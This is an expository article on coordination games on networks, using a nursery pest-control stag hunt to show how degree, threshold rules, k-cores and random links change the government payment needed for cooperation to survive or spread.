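# Cooperation on Networks of Local and Random Links: How the Number of Neighbours Sets the Incentive Needed

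## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

A coordination game on a network is a model of agents who each choose an action and do best when it matches their neighbours' actions. Economists use such games to study technical standards and social norms, and engineers use them for tasks too hard for one machine. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (Wang, Akyol and Vasconcelos, 2026) is meant to apply to robots and AI agents as well as people. In many of these games one action is cooperative, and taking it leaves an agent worse off unless enough neighbours take it too. A government, or anyone else who wants cooperation to last, may then have to pay for it. The payment needed can rise or fall as agents acquire more neighbours.

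A plant nursery, for example, can spend money to keep an invasive pest off its land, but the pest can still arrive from the nursery next door or in a delivery from a trading partner at the other end of the country. The nursery then loses the money it spent, and its stock still suffers. A manager deciding whether to pay for pest control therefore has to guess what neighbours and trading partners will do, while they have to guess what the manager will do.

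### A game with two stable outcomes

Kleczkowski, Bate and colleagues (2018), in *Weakest-link control of invasive species*, chose a simple set of payoffs for such nurseries. Healthy stock earns 16 in each round, affected stock earns 6, and control costs 6, all in arbitrary units. A nursery that cooperates, meaning that it pays for control, also receives a payment p from the government. A nursery that does nothing ends up with affected stock whatever its neighbour does. With a single neighbour the payoffs are:

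| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 16 − 6 + p = 10 + p | 6 − 6 + p = p |
| Do not cooperate | 6 | 6 |

If the neighbour cooperates, cooperating is the better choice even without a payment, since 10 is more than 6. If the neighbour does not, cooperating earns only p, so the manager is better off saving the money unless p reaches 6. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only its own action. For any payment between 0 and 6, the nurseries have two Nash equilibria in which players do not randomise. In one, both cooperate, and in the other, neither does.

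Game theorists call a game with this structure a stag hunt, after a passage by Rousseau in which hunters must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, but one runs off after a passing hare. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs: a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of a stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone brings nothing. Skyrms finds the same structure in Hume's examples of two men rowing a boat and two neighbours draining a meadow. Hume thought that two people could manage the meadow but a thousand could not. Skyrms agrees for hunts that need every participant, because each additional person is one more to trust.

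The two equilibria have different attractions. Mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant, which means that it pays everyone more (10 + p each, against 6). The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is the better reply to a neighbour who is equally likely to do either thing. To find it, let q be the probability that the neighbour cooperates. The expected payoff from cooperating is then

q(10 + p) + (1 − q)p = 10q + p,

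and the payoff from not cooperating is 6. The two are equal when p = 6 − 10q. At even odds, q = 1/2, the manager is indifferent at p = 1. Below that payment the risk-dominant choice is to do nothing, although both nurseries would be richer if both cooperated. Above it, cooperation is payoff-dominant and risk-dominant at once.

The same formula gives the payment for other beliefs. A manager who is sure that the neighbour will do nothing needs 6, the full cost of control. One who puts the chance of cooperation at 60% needs no payment. The hunters in Skyrms's version need more confidence, 75%, before they leave the hares alone. Rearranged, the formula gives the confidence a manager needs at payment p, which is (6 − p)/10. Wang and colleagues use this kind of number to describe a stag hunt. They call it the difficulty of the task and show that both equilibria exist as long as it lies between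 0 and 1. The nurseries' task has a difficulty of 0.6 without payment, and each unit of payment lowers it by 0.1.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the literature on cooperation concerns a different game, the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950, and Albert Tucker gave it its name and the story about prison sentences, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry.

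One change to the table turns the nurseries' game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a nursery had healthy stock if, and only if, its neighbour cooperated. A manager who did nothing beside a cooperator would then sell healthy plants without paying for control, and earn 16 instead of 6. Doing nothing would earn 16 against 10 + p for cooperating if the neighbour cooperated, and 6 against p if the neighbour did not. It would therefore be the better choice for every payment p below 6, whatever the manager believed the neighbour would do. In the stag hunt, a manager who trusts the neighbour to cooperate needs a smaller payment. Trust does not reduce the payment needed in the prisoner's dilemma, so a finding about incentives in one game may not hold in the other.

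Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Skyrms's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect (the usual word for not cooperating). If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. After every round there is a 60% chance of another, which makes 2.5 rounds on average. Players either always defect or play a strategy called trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and defects from then on. Two trigger players expect 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 each. A constant defector who meets a trigger player expects only 7, from 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one. Against a constant defector, though, trigger gets 4 and constant defection gets 5. Each strategy is the best reply to itself, as in a stag hunt, so a player who chooses trigger must still trust the other to do the same.

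### Neighbours, links and distance

The degree of an agent, written k, is the number of neighbours it has. Physicists also call it the coordination number. The average degree of a network is the mean of k over all agents. It equals twice the number of links divided by the number of agents, because every link has two ends.

In one example, twelve nurseries are arranged like the hours on a clock face, each linked to the nursery on either side. These twelve links are local, meaning they connect agents that are close in space. Every nursery has two links, so its degree is 2, and the average degree is also 2. The path length between two agents is the number of links on the shortest route between them. It is six between the nurseries at 12 o'clock and 6 o'clock, and the average over all pairs is about 3.3.

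If a trading link is added between nurseries 12 and 6, each of them has three neighbours, and the average degree rises to 26/12, or about 2.2. This could be a random or long-range link, which is one whose ends are chosen without regard to distance. The two nurseries are now one step apart, and the route from 1 to 7 shrinks from six steps to three. The average path length over all pairs falls to about 2.7. The new link changes both the number of neighbours and the distances, so the two effects have to be separated to find out which one affects cooperation. One way is to compare adding links with moving existing ones. In the ring model in *Scaling and percolation in the small-world network model* (Newman and Watts, 1999), adding links raises the average degree, while moving the ends of existing links leaves it unchanged.

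A third measure, the clustering coefficient, is the average share of pairs of an agent's neighbours that are also neighbours of each other. On the clock face it is zero, since the nurseries at 1 and 11 both adjoin 12 but not each other. If every nursery were also linked to the nurseries two places away, it would have four neighbours, and three of the six pairs among them would be linked, so the coefficient would be one half. Newman's *Models of the Small World* gives the formula 3(k − 2)/(4(k − 1)) for a large ring on which every agent is linked to its k nearest neighbours. The coefficient approaches three quarters as k grows.

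A small-world network has mostly local links, but enough random ones to make its paths short. Few random links are needed. Newman reports simulations by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz of 1,000 agents with ten neighbours each. The average path length was 50 on a ring with only local links. Moving about one link in 64 to a random place reduced it to 7.4, just over twice the 3.2 of a wholly random network.

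The usual standard of comparison is the well-mixed population, in which every agent is equally likely to meet every other. An agent there has no particular neighbours and needs to know only what share of the population cooperates. Skyrms and Pemantle, in *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation*, observe that the standard models of evolutionary game theory all assume a well-mixed population, largely because it keeps the mathematics manageable.

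Networks also allow outcomes that a pair of players cannot produce. *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026) describes equilibria of a coordination game in which whole clusters settle on different actions. The nursery payoffs allow this too. Suppose there are two groups of five nurseries. Each nursery is linked to every other in its group, a single link joins the groups, and each nursery earns the average over its links. With no payment, a nursery cooperates if at least 60% of its neighbours do. One group can then cooperate while the other does nothing, and no nursery gains by changing. Even on the link between the groups, the cooperating nursery has four cooperating neighbours out of five, and the other nursery has only one out of five.

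### Four meanings of the critical incentive

Since a network can stay in any of several states, the smallest payment that makes cooperation work depends on the network's starting state and how much time is allowed. "Critical incentive" is a general term for four different payments.

| Threshold | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Individual threshold | The payment at which one agent, given its beliefs about its neighbours, is indifferent between cooperating and not |
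| Survival threshold | The smallest payment at which cooperation persists when most agents cooperate at the start |
| Spread threshold | The smallest payment at which cooperation grows from a few agents to the whole network |
| Long-run selection threshold | The payment above which chance errors or mutations favour cooperation over a very long time |

All four can differ in the same game. One example is a large well-mixed population with the nursery payoffs, in which agents earn the average over their encounters. When agents revise their action, they choose the better reply to the current share of cooperators. Cooperating is the better reply when that share is above (6 − p)/10.

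Suppose 80% of the agents cooperate. With no payment, the others need only 60% to be cooperating before they join, so they soon do. Cooperation would survive even if cooperators were charged any amount below 2 a round, so the survival threshold is −2. If only 20% cooperate at the start, others will join only if a payment of 4 lowers the share they need to 20%. This payment is the spread threshold for that start. The threshold is higher when fewer agents cooperate at the start, and approaches 6 as their share approaches zero. The individual threshold depends on the share of agents that an agent expects to cooperate, and is 3 for an agent who expects 30%.

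The long-run selection threshold is the payment above which a population spends almost all its time cooperating, when agents occasionally choose the wrong action by mistake. In a population of 101 with no payment, about 40 simultaneous mistakes are enough to move everyone from cooperating to not cooperating, and about 60 are needed to move them back. When mistakes are rare, the population spends almost all its time in the state that takes fewer mistakes to reach, which here is the one without cooperation. Weidenholzer (2010) works through a game with the same proportions in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, a survey of this literature. In a large population, the threshold is a payment of 1, where the two changes require equal numbers of mistakes and risk dominance switches from not cooperating to cooperating.

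The gap between 1 and 4 matters to anyone setting a payment. At p = 2 the long run favours cooperation, but a population that starts with 20% cooperators will first lose them all and then have to wait for about 40 agents to err at once. If each errs with a small probability ε, the expected wait grows like (1/ε)⁴⁰, which is far too long to be useful to a government. The threshold of 1 also depends on how agents treat risk. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that long-run selection switches between the equilibrium with the better worst case and the payoff-dominant one when a parameter for the agents' attitude to risk passes a single critical value.

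If the same agents are on a ring with two neighbours each, a nursery at the edge of a cooperating group always has one neighbour who cooperates. That is enough once p is above 1, so a pair of adjacent cooperators can win over the whole ring at a payment that would leave them isolated in a well-mixed population. In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asks more generally on which networks behaviour that begins with a finite number of players can spread to an infinite population. The result for the ring assumes that one good neighbour can make up for one bad one. If a single careless neighbour is enough to spoil the stock, the nursery at the edge gains nothing from its cooperating neighbour, and the spread threshold on the same ring is 6.

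## Stating how the payoff depends on the neighbours

The spread threshold on the ring is 1 in one case and 6 in the other, although the links and the payoffs for a single neighbour are the same. The cases differ only in how many cooperating neighbours are enough, and that number also determines whether an extra neighbour raises or lowers the individual threshold.

In the simplest cases, a cooperator's stock stays healthy if enough of its neighbours cooperate. Let S be the probability that they do. It takes the place of q, the chance that a single neighbour cooperates, in the earlier formula, so the individual threshold is

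p = 6 − 10S.

S depends on q, on the number of neighbours k, and on what counts as enough. The calculations below assume at first that each neighbour cooperates independently with the same probability q.

### Every neighbour must cooperate

Kleczkowski and colleagues use the weakest-link rule, under which cooperating pays off only if every neighbour cooperates. Their managers estimate the chance of this by multiplying the chances for the separate neighbours. If these are all equal to q, then S = q^k and

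p = 6 − 10q^k.

Suppose a manager thinks each neighbour has an 80% chance of cooperating. With two neighbours, the chance that both cooperate is 64%, and the manager needs no payment. The minimum payment needed is 0.88 with three neighbours, 1.90 with four and 4.32 with eight, and it approaches 6, the full cost of control, as the number of neighbours grows. To cooperate without a payment, a manager with two neighbours must think each is at least about 77% likely to cooperate, and a manager with eight must think each is at least about 94% likely to.

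The rule suits pests that trigger heavy restrictions. Kleczkowski and colleagues give the example of *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that infects more than 350 kinds of plant. When they wrote, European Union rules restricted plant movement within 10 kilometres of an outbreak for up to five years, so one careless trader could close down many careful ones.

Suppose the pest spreads less easily, so that each neighbour that does nothing passes it on with probability r, and a cooperator's stock stays healthy if no neighbour passes it on. Then S = (1 − r(1 − q))^k, which reduces to the weakest-link formula when r = 1. At q = 0.8 and r = 0.1, the threshold still rises with every neighbour, but a manager needs a payment only with 26 or more neighbours.

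### The payoff follows the share of neighbours who cooperate

Now suppose that a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours out of four saves three quarters of the extra income from healthy stock. Its payoff is then 10 times the share of neighbours who cooperate, plus p. The expected share is q whatever the degree, so

p = 6 − 10q.

A manager who thinks each neighbour has a 30% chance of cooperating needs a payment of 3, whether there are two neighbours or two hundred. This holds even if the neighbours do not act independently, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages.

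Degree can still matter if managers respond to what their neighbours did in the last round. With no payment, a nursery cooperates if at least 60% of its neighbours do. Rounded up to whole neighbours, that means 2 of 2, 2 of 3, 3 of 4 or 3 of 5, which are shares of 100%, 67%, 75% and 60%. Under the same rule, cooperation therefore gets easier from two neighbours to three and harder from three to four. Anyone who simulated only two of these degrees could mistake the rounding for an effect of degree.

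Payments also work in steps for this reason. A nursery with two neighbours needs both until the payment reaches 1, and then one is enough. With three neighbours, one is enough only once the payment reaches 2.67.

The steps get smaller as the degree rises. *Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks* (2026) simulates behaviour that spreads once a given share of neighbours has passed it on. It uses networks with an average degree of 100 so that the number of neighbours required, which must be whole, changes in small steps as the share changes.

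### A fixed number of neighbours must cooperate

In other cases a nursery needs a certain number of cooperating neighbours, however many others it has. For example, a shared pest-monitoring scheme might protect a nursery once two of its neighbours take part. The probability that at least two of k neighbours cooperate is

S = 1 − (1 − q)^k − kq(1 − q)^(k − 1),

where the two subtracted terms are the chances that none cooperates and that exactly one does. A manager who trusts each neighbour at only 30% needs a payment of 5.1 with two neighbours, 2.5 with four and 0.2 with six. From seven neighbours on, the manager needs no payment at all.

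The table gives the individual threshold under each rule for a trusting manager (q = 0.8) and a wary one (q = 0.3). A negative number means the manager would cooperate even if charged that amount.

| What is enough | q | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 8 | Effect of more neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neighbours (weakest-link rule) | 0.8 | −0.40 | 0.88 | 1.90 | 4.32 | Raises the threshold |
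| | 0.3 | 5.10 | 5.73 | 5.92 | 6.00 | |
| Payoff follows the share (share rule) | 0.8 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 | None |
| | 0.3 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | |
| Two neighbours (number rule) | 0.8 | −0.40 | −2.96 | −3.73 | −4.00 | Lowers the threshold |
| | 0.3 | 5.10 | 3.84 | 2.52 | −1.45 | |

With two neighbours, the weakest-link rule and the number rule are the same, since both require two out of two to cooperate. A third neighbour makes the weakest-link rule harder to meet, because all three must then cooperate, but makes the number rule easier to meet, because any two of the three are enough.

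### A test on random networks

Dall'Asta (2021), in *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, compared the effects of a fixed share and a fixed number in simulations. The networks had 10,000 agents joined at random, with an average degree of 6 or 10. Some agents cooperated at the start, and agents then revised their actions, cooperating if a large enough share of their neighbours did.

Dall'Asta first set the required share at 0.3 in both networks. The denser network needed more initial cooperators than the sparser one for cooperation to take over. Dall'Asta then lowered the required share in the denser network to 0.18, so that the average agent in either network needed 1.8 cooperating neighbours, or two in practice. The denser network now needed fewer initial cooperators than the sparser one. The pattern was the same under two other rules for revising actions, in which agents learned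 from past play.

The first result is consistent with the table, where degree has no effect under the share rule. The table concerns an agent with a given belief, while the simulated agents respond to the neighbours they happen to have. Suppose 10% of agents cooperate at the start. An agent with six neighbours needs at least two cooperators among them, which has an 11% chance of happening. An agent with ten neighbours needs at least three, which has a 7% chance. If two were enough for the agent with ten neighbours, the chance would be 26%. The share of cooperators varies more among small neighbourhoods, so more of them have an unusually high share from which cooperation can grow.

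Dall'Asta's second comparison only approximates a number rule, because each agent's requirement still depends on its own degree. At a required share of 0.18, an agent with five neighbours needs one cooperator and an agent with twelve needs three. The simulations measured how many initial cooperators a network needs, not how large a payment. For nurseries under the share rule, however, a required share of 0.3 corresponds to a payment of 3, and 0.18 to a payment of 4.2. Raising the payment by 1.2 would therefore more than offset the four extra neighbours.

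### Complementary actions

Economists call actions strategic complements when an agent gains more from taking an action when more of its neighbours take it. This holds under all three rules in the table, so knowing that actions are complements is not enough to predict the effect of degree.

The best-known general results on degree assume something close to the number rule. *Network Games* (Galeotti, Goyal and colleagues, 2010) studies agents who know how many neighbours they will have but not who those neighbours will be, such as a student who chooses which languages to learn before a career in diplomacy. Many of its results rely on Property A, the condition that adding a neighbour who does not act leaves an agent's payoff unchanged. The number rule meets this condition. The weakest-link rule fails it because such a neighbour spoils the stock, and the share rule fails it because such a neighbour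 dilutes the share.

Galeotti and colleagues study the case where Property A holds, actions are strict complements, and neighbours' degrees are independent of one another. They prove that in every equilibrium where agents of equal degree behave alike, agents with more neighbours act at least as much as agents with fewer. They compare an agent with k neighbours to one with k + 1. The two face the same choice if the extra neighbour does nothing, and the second has more reason to act if that neighbour acts. They also show that for any equilibrium in which action rises with degree, if agents come to expect their neighbours to have more links, there is a corresponding equilibrium in which everyone acts at least as much as before.

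The results depend on what agents know. In one example, the agents know the whole network, which consists of a group of three and a group of four, each fully linked. Either group can act while the other does not, so the better-connected agents may be the ones who do not act. Uncertainty about the neighbours removes many such outcomes, but not if agents link only to others of the same degree. Agents of each degree then interact only with one another and can settle on either action.

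Galeotti and colleagues also consider payoffs that depend on the share of neighbours who act. The effect of degree then depends on the shape of the payoff, because the share varies less around its average of q as the number of neighbours grows. Less variation helps a cooperator if the first few cooperating neighbours bring most of the benefit (a concave payoff), but hurts one if the last few do (a convex payoff).

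In the nursery example, let s be the share of neighbours who cooperate. If the benefit is 10s² instead of 10s, so that the last few neighbours to cooperate add the most, the wary manager's threshold rises from 4.05 with two neighbours to 4.58 with four. If the benefit is 10(2s − s²), so that the first few add the most, the threshold falls from 1.95 to 1.43. The weakest-link rule is the extreme convex case, since the whole benefit arrives with the last neighbour. The share rule in the table is a straight line between these two curves, so the threshold does not depend on the number of neighbours.

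### Groups that can keep cooperating

The formulas so far describe one agent with a belief, but whether a group can keep cooperating depends on how its members are linked. For the number rule, the relevant part of the network is the k-core, the largest part in which every agent has at least k neighbours who also belong to it. Here k is the number of cooperators an agent needs, not its degree. *Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) describes how to find the k-core by repeatedly removing every agent with fewer than k remaining neighbours until there are no such agents left.

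The agents who remain can all cooperate, because each has enough cooperating neighbours. No one else can cooperate in any equilibrium. Langtry and colleagues credit this result to Gagnon and Goyal (2017), who use it in *Networks, markets, and inequality* to study people choosing between markets and their social networks. If every agent needs two cooperators, the whole ring of twelve nurseries can cooperate. Cutting one link leaves the two nurseries it connected with one neighbour each. Those two drop out, then their neighbours do, and eventually the whole ring does.

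Adding a link can never shrink the k-core, but it can break up a cooperating group under the share rule. Neary (2026), in *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games*, gives a six-player example in which players cooperate only if more than 60% of their neighbours do, nearly the same requirement as for nurseries with no payment. Players A to E are linked in a row, and F is linked only to C, in the middle. The game has four equilibria: all six players cooperate, none do, only C, D, E and F do, or only A, B, C and F do.

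Suppose C, D, E and F are cooperating, and someone adds a link between A and F. Half of F's neighbours now cooperate, which is too few, so F stops. C is left with one cooperating neighbour out of three and stops as well, followed by D and E. Under a number rule that requires two cooperating neighbours, by contrast, nobody could cooperate before the link was added, because the network had no closed loop and removing its end players step by step removed everyone. The new link closes a loop through A, B, C and F, so these four can now cooperate.

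Neary also shows how to check whether such a collapse depends on the order in which players revise their actions. From any starting point, let every player who wants to stop cooperating do so until no more want to, and then let those who want to start do so. This leads to the equilibrium with the least cooperation that the players can reach by revising one at a time. Reversing the two steps leads to the one with the most cooperation. For C, D, E and F after the new link, both orders end with no cooperation, so the collapse is certain. A payment slightly above 1 would prevent it, since F would then need less than half of its neighbours to cooperate.

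Langtry and colleagues put the different rules on the same scale by dividing the weight of each of an agent's links by the number of cooperators the agent needs. Every agent then needs links to cooperators with a total weight of at least 1. Under the weakest-link rule, an agent's links weigh exactly 1 in total, so losing any one cooperator puts the agent below the threshold. Under a 60% share rule, they weigh about 1.67 regardless of the number of neighbours, k. Under a rule requiring two cooperators, they weigh k/2, so each additional neighbour lets the agent lose one more cooperator. The table shows the same pattern, but this calculation requires no assumption about beliefs.

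The largest group that can cooperate may grow suddenly as links are added. *Introduction to graphs* describes this for random networks in which every agent needs three neighbours. Almost no network with an average degree below about 3.35 has a 3-core of substantial size, but just above that degree the 3-core contains about 27% of all agents. Adding a few links to a network slightly too sparse for a number rule may therefore raise the share of agents who can cooperate from almost none to about a quarter. These agents would still have to start cooperating at roughly the same time, because the k-core shows only which agents could keep cooperating together.

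The kind of link matters too, even when the average degree stays the same. *Dynamics of k-core percolation* (2008) began with a triangular grid, in which each site has six neighbours, and replaced some of the local links with random ones. A small share of random links made the 4-core much more resistant to the loss of sites. In *Nucleation phenomena and extreme vulnerability of spatial k-core systems* (2023), longer links made networks more robust if each agent needed at most two neighbours. If agents needed three or more, however, links above a certain length could turn local failures into a catastrophic collapse. The more neighbours agents needed, the shorter that length was.

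### Finding out which rule applies

One can choose between the rules by asking how the benefit to a cooperator changes when the cooperator gains a neighbour who does nothing. If the new neighbour can undo all the benefit, the case is close to the weakest-link rule. If the new neighbour only reduces the benefit in proportion, a share rule applies, and if the benefit doesn't change, a number rule applies. For nurseries, the answer depends on how easily the pest spreads and on what the authorities do after an outbreak.

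One should also check whether costs grow with the number of links. In many models, including Dall'Asta's and Neary's, an agent plays the same game with every neighbour and adds up the payoffs. Both the benefit of cooperating and the income given up then grow with k, which produces a share rule. But if the government pays each nursery a single amount p, that amount has to cover all the links, and the threshold becomes p = k(6 − 10q). The wary manager still needs 3 per link, so the payment per nursery rises from 6 with two neighbours to 12 with four.

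Data can help to distinguish a threshold based on the share of neighbours from one based on their number if agents differ in degree. If everyone has the same degree, each share corresponds to one number, and the two rules predict the same behaviour. *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) applies a simple test to smoking among 1,221 students at an American high school. The test counts the students whose behaviour does not match each possible threshold and keeps the threshold with the fewest mismatches. The best share, 55% of friends, left 438 mismatches, and the best number, two friends, left 486. Predicting that every student smoked would have left about 600.

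The share of smoking friends fits better, but it still misclassifies more than a third of the students. Allowing the threshold to differ by school year removed only 24 more mismatches. Smoking may also affect who becomes friends, instead of friends affecting who smokes. If smokers choose other smokers as friends, they will have a high share of smoking friends even if nobody influences anyone.

*Local cascades induced global contagion* (2016), a study of people who bought credit on the calling service Skype, adds only weak evidence that the share of contacts who have bought matters, rather than the number. It recorded how many of each buyer's contacts had bought earlier. When these counts were divided by the buyer's number of contacts, the distributions for people with few and many contacts matched, and the average share was 0.19. But much the same match would appear if people ignored their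 contacts. At any given time a certain fraction of all users has bought, so a person who buys at a random moment will have about that fraction of earlier buyers among their contacts, however many contacts they have.

Other data point to different rules. Dall'Asta cites Twitter data on protest recruitment in Spain that fit a threshold proportional to the number of contacts. On the blogging site LiveJournal, the chance of joining a group rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of friends in it, so each additional friend added less than the one before.

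Experiments can avoid some of these problems by asking people what they would do in each situation. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked 399 participants whether they would adopt a product if 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of four other people had adopted it, with real money at stake. In about 93% of the response patterns, more adopters never put a participant off, so the pattern had either a clear threshold or none at all. When the odds were fully known, participants who adopted an attractive product required 0.30 adopters on average, compared with 1.83 for those who adopted an unattractive one.

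Every participant had four peers, so it is unclear from the answers whether "two" meant two people or half of the peers. Asking the same participants about groups of four and eight peers would distinguish these meanings. A product's payoff also did not depend on how many others adopted it, so the peers' choices mattered only as information. An experiment on nurseries would need payoffs that depend on what the neighbours do.

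### When neighbours do not act independently

The formula p = 6 − 10S holds for the all-or-nothing rules whether or not neighbours act independently. Calculating S from q assumes that they do, but this assumption often fails. They may face the same pest or respond to the same news, and if they are linked to one another they may copy each other.

In the extreme case, either all of an agent's neighbours cooperate or none does. S then equals q under both the weakest-link rule and the number rule, so the threshold is 6 − 10q, as under the share rule, and does not depend on degree. With eight neighbours, the trusting manager's threshold under the weakest-link rule falls from 4.32 to −2, while the wary manager's threshold under the number rule rises from −1.45 to 3. Weaker positive dependence among neighbours' choices gives thresholds in between, so ignoring it exaggerates the effect of degree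 under both rules.

Local networks are especially prone to this problem because cooperators form clusters. If half the nurseries on a ring of 256, the size that Kleczkowski and colleagues simulate, cooperate in one unbroken block, then 126 nurseries (49%), all inside the block, have two cooperating neighbours. Independence would imply 25%. A threshold based on the average q of one half would be 3.5 for every nursery, but almost every cooperator needs no payment and every nursery outside the block needs 6.

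Dall'Asta reports a similar failure in a more elaborate calculation, which treats the branches of the network around each agent as separate. The calculation works well on random networks but gives wrong results on a mostly local network with an average degree of 4 and 1% of links moved at random, because short loops connect an agent's neighbours to each other.

Records of past behaviour provide a direct test of whether neighbours cooperate independently. For agents with a given number of neighbours, one can count how often all the neighbours cooperated in the same round and compare that frequency with the product of their separate cooperation rates. Two neighbours who each cooperate in 80% of rounds would both cooperate in about 64% of rounds if they acted independently, but in 80% if they always lapsed in the same rounds. The observed frequency can then replace q^k in the formula, preferably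 with separate counts for agents who cooperate and agents who do not.

Even without such records, q limits the chance that all k neighbours cooperate, which is at most q and at least 1 − k(1 − q). If a manager thinks each neighbour is 80% likely to cooperate, the weakest-link threshold therefore lies between −2 and 0 with two neighbours, between −2 and 4 with four, and between −2 and 6 with eight.

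## Adding links or moving them: the pest-control model

Under the weakest-link rule, each extra neighbour raises the payment that a manager with given beliefs needs. In practice, managers change their beliefs as they watch their neighbours. Kleczkowski and colleagues simulated this process for 256 nurseries on a ring, then introduced random links either by adding new links or by moving old ones.

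### Two ways to bring in random links

Both methods start from a ring of M agents with two links each. Adding m random links raises the average degree to 2 + 2m/M. With 256 nurseries and 128 added links, the average is 3, but about 37% of nurseries receive no new links and stay at two, while the rest have three or more.

Watts and Strogatz's method moves links instead. For each link on the ring in turn, it detaches one end with a fixed probability and attaches it to a randomly chosen agent. It never links an agent to itself or links the same pair twice. The number of links does not change, so the average degree remains 2, but some agents lose a link and others gain one or more.

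The exact shares depend on which end moves. Barrat and Weigt, in *On the properties of small-world network models*, assume that each agent keeps its own end of the link to its clockwise neighbour, and only the far end can move. Every agent then has at least one link. It has another if its anticlockwise neighbour's link stays in place, plus any moved links that land on it. If a share φ of all links moves, the number that land on a given agent follows a Poisson distribution with mean φ in a large network. The share of agents with three or more links is then

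1 − (1 + φ²)e^(−φ).

Moving 128 of the 256 links (φ = 1/2) gives a share of about 24%. If either end of a link were equally likely to move, the share would be about 26%, and about 4% of nurseries would lose all their links.

| Network of 256 nurseries | Average degree | One link | Two links | Three or more | Four or more | Average degree of a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 |
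| 128 links moved | 2 | 30% | 45% | 24% | 5% | 2.4 |
| 128 links added | 3 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 26% | 3.3 |

The last column is an average over the ends of all links, so a nursery with four links counts four times. This average is higher than the average degree whenever degrees differ, because nurseries with more links are neighbours of more nurseries.

Moving links can also break the ring into separate pieces, which adding links never does. Newman and Watts chose to add links in their model partly because the distance between separate pieces is infinite, and so is any average that includes it.

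### How the managers decide

The payoffs are those of the nursery game under the weakest-link rule. In each round, managers estimate the probability that each neighbour will cooperate as the weighted share of past rounds in which that neighbour cooperated. The latest of these rounds has a weight of 1, and a round j rounds earlier has a weight of e^(−j/τ).

The parameter τ measures the length of managers' memory. At τ = 0, only the last round counts. At τ = 1, a single lapse after a long perfect record lowers a manager's estimate of a neighbour from 100% to 37%. At τ = 10, the same lapse lowers the estimate only to 90%.

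The manager multiplies the estimates for all neighbours to get S, the chance that every one of them will cooperate. The expected gain from cooperating instead of doing nothing is 10S + p − 6. A manager who makes no errors cooperates whenever this gain is zero or more. To allow for errors, Kleczkowski and colleagues let managers cooperate with probability

1/(1 + e^(−λ(10S + p − 6))).

Errors are rare when λ is large, and at λ = 0 the manager cooperates half the time, whatever the payoffs. Errors are also more common when the choice makes little difference to the manager's expected payoff. Suppose λ = 1 and the payment is 5. A manager who is sure that some neighbour will not cooperate expects to lose 1 by cooperating, but still does so 27% of the time. If the manager is instead sure that all the neighbours will cooperate, the expected gain from cooperating is 9, and errors are very unlikely.

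The simulations began with a random 80% or 20% of nurseries cooperating. The 80% start represents an industry where pest control is already normal, and its critical payment is a survival threshold. The critical payment for the 20% start is a spread threshold.

### Results on the ring

When there are no errors and managers remember only the last round, both thresholds equal 6, the full cost of control. A manager who has just seen a neighbour lapse expects another lapse, so S is zero and control is worthwhile only if the payment covers its whole cost. At any lower payment, a nursery cooperates only if both its neighbours did so in the previous round. It therefore cooperates after t rounds only if t + 1 particular nurseries all cooperated at the start. If 80% of nurseries on a large ring cooperate at the start, the share after t rounds is 0.8^(t + 1), which is 64% after one round, 51% after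 two and 21% after six.

Errors lower the critical payment. When Kleczkowski and colleagues set λ to 1, cooperation was high at some payments below 6, and partial cooperation persisted at even lower ones. This happens because managers at the edge of a cooperating group lose little by cooperating next to a nursery that does not when the payment is close to 6, so they often cooperate by mistake and the group holds together.

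This threshold can be estimated roughly from the chance that a manager who sees a lapse copies it. With λ = 1 and no memory, this chance is 73% at a payment of 5 and 50% at a payment of 6. Physicists call this kind of spread directed percolation. Its computed tipping point on a ring is about 71%, so lapses die out if managers copy them less often than that, which happens at payments above about 5.1.

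Too many errors prevent full cooperation. At λ = 0.2 and a payment of 6, even a manager who is sure that all the neighbours will cooperate cooperates only 88% of the time. Errors also produce some cooperation without payment, as a manager who is sure that a neighbour will not cooperate still cooperates 23% of the time. Kleczkowski and colleagues found both effects in their simulations.

The effect of memory depends on whether managers make errors. If they make none, the critical payment remains 6 however long they remember, but longer memory slows the collapse of cooperation. When a nursery stops cooperating for good, a neighbouring manager with τ = 10 and no payment gives up once trust in that nursery falls below 60%, which takes six lapses. A payment of 5 only delays this until trust falls below 10%, which takes 24 lapses.

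Kleczkowski and colleagues measured how long the share of cooperators took to fall from 80% to 20% with no payment and no errors, and fitted the formula 5.3 × τ^1.8 rounds. Doubling τ multiplies the time by about 3.5, and at τ = 10 the formula gives about 330 rounds. The time an edge nursery takes to lose trust is only proportional to τ, so something else must also slow the decline. Managers with long memories may ignore some early lapses, which then never spread. The fit accounts for 74% of the variation (on logarithmic scales) and cannot hold for very short memories, because at τ = 0 it gives zero rounds, whereas the calculation for the ring gives about seven.

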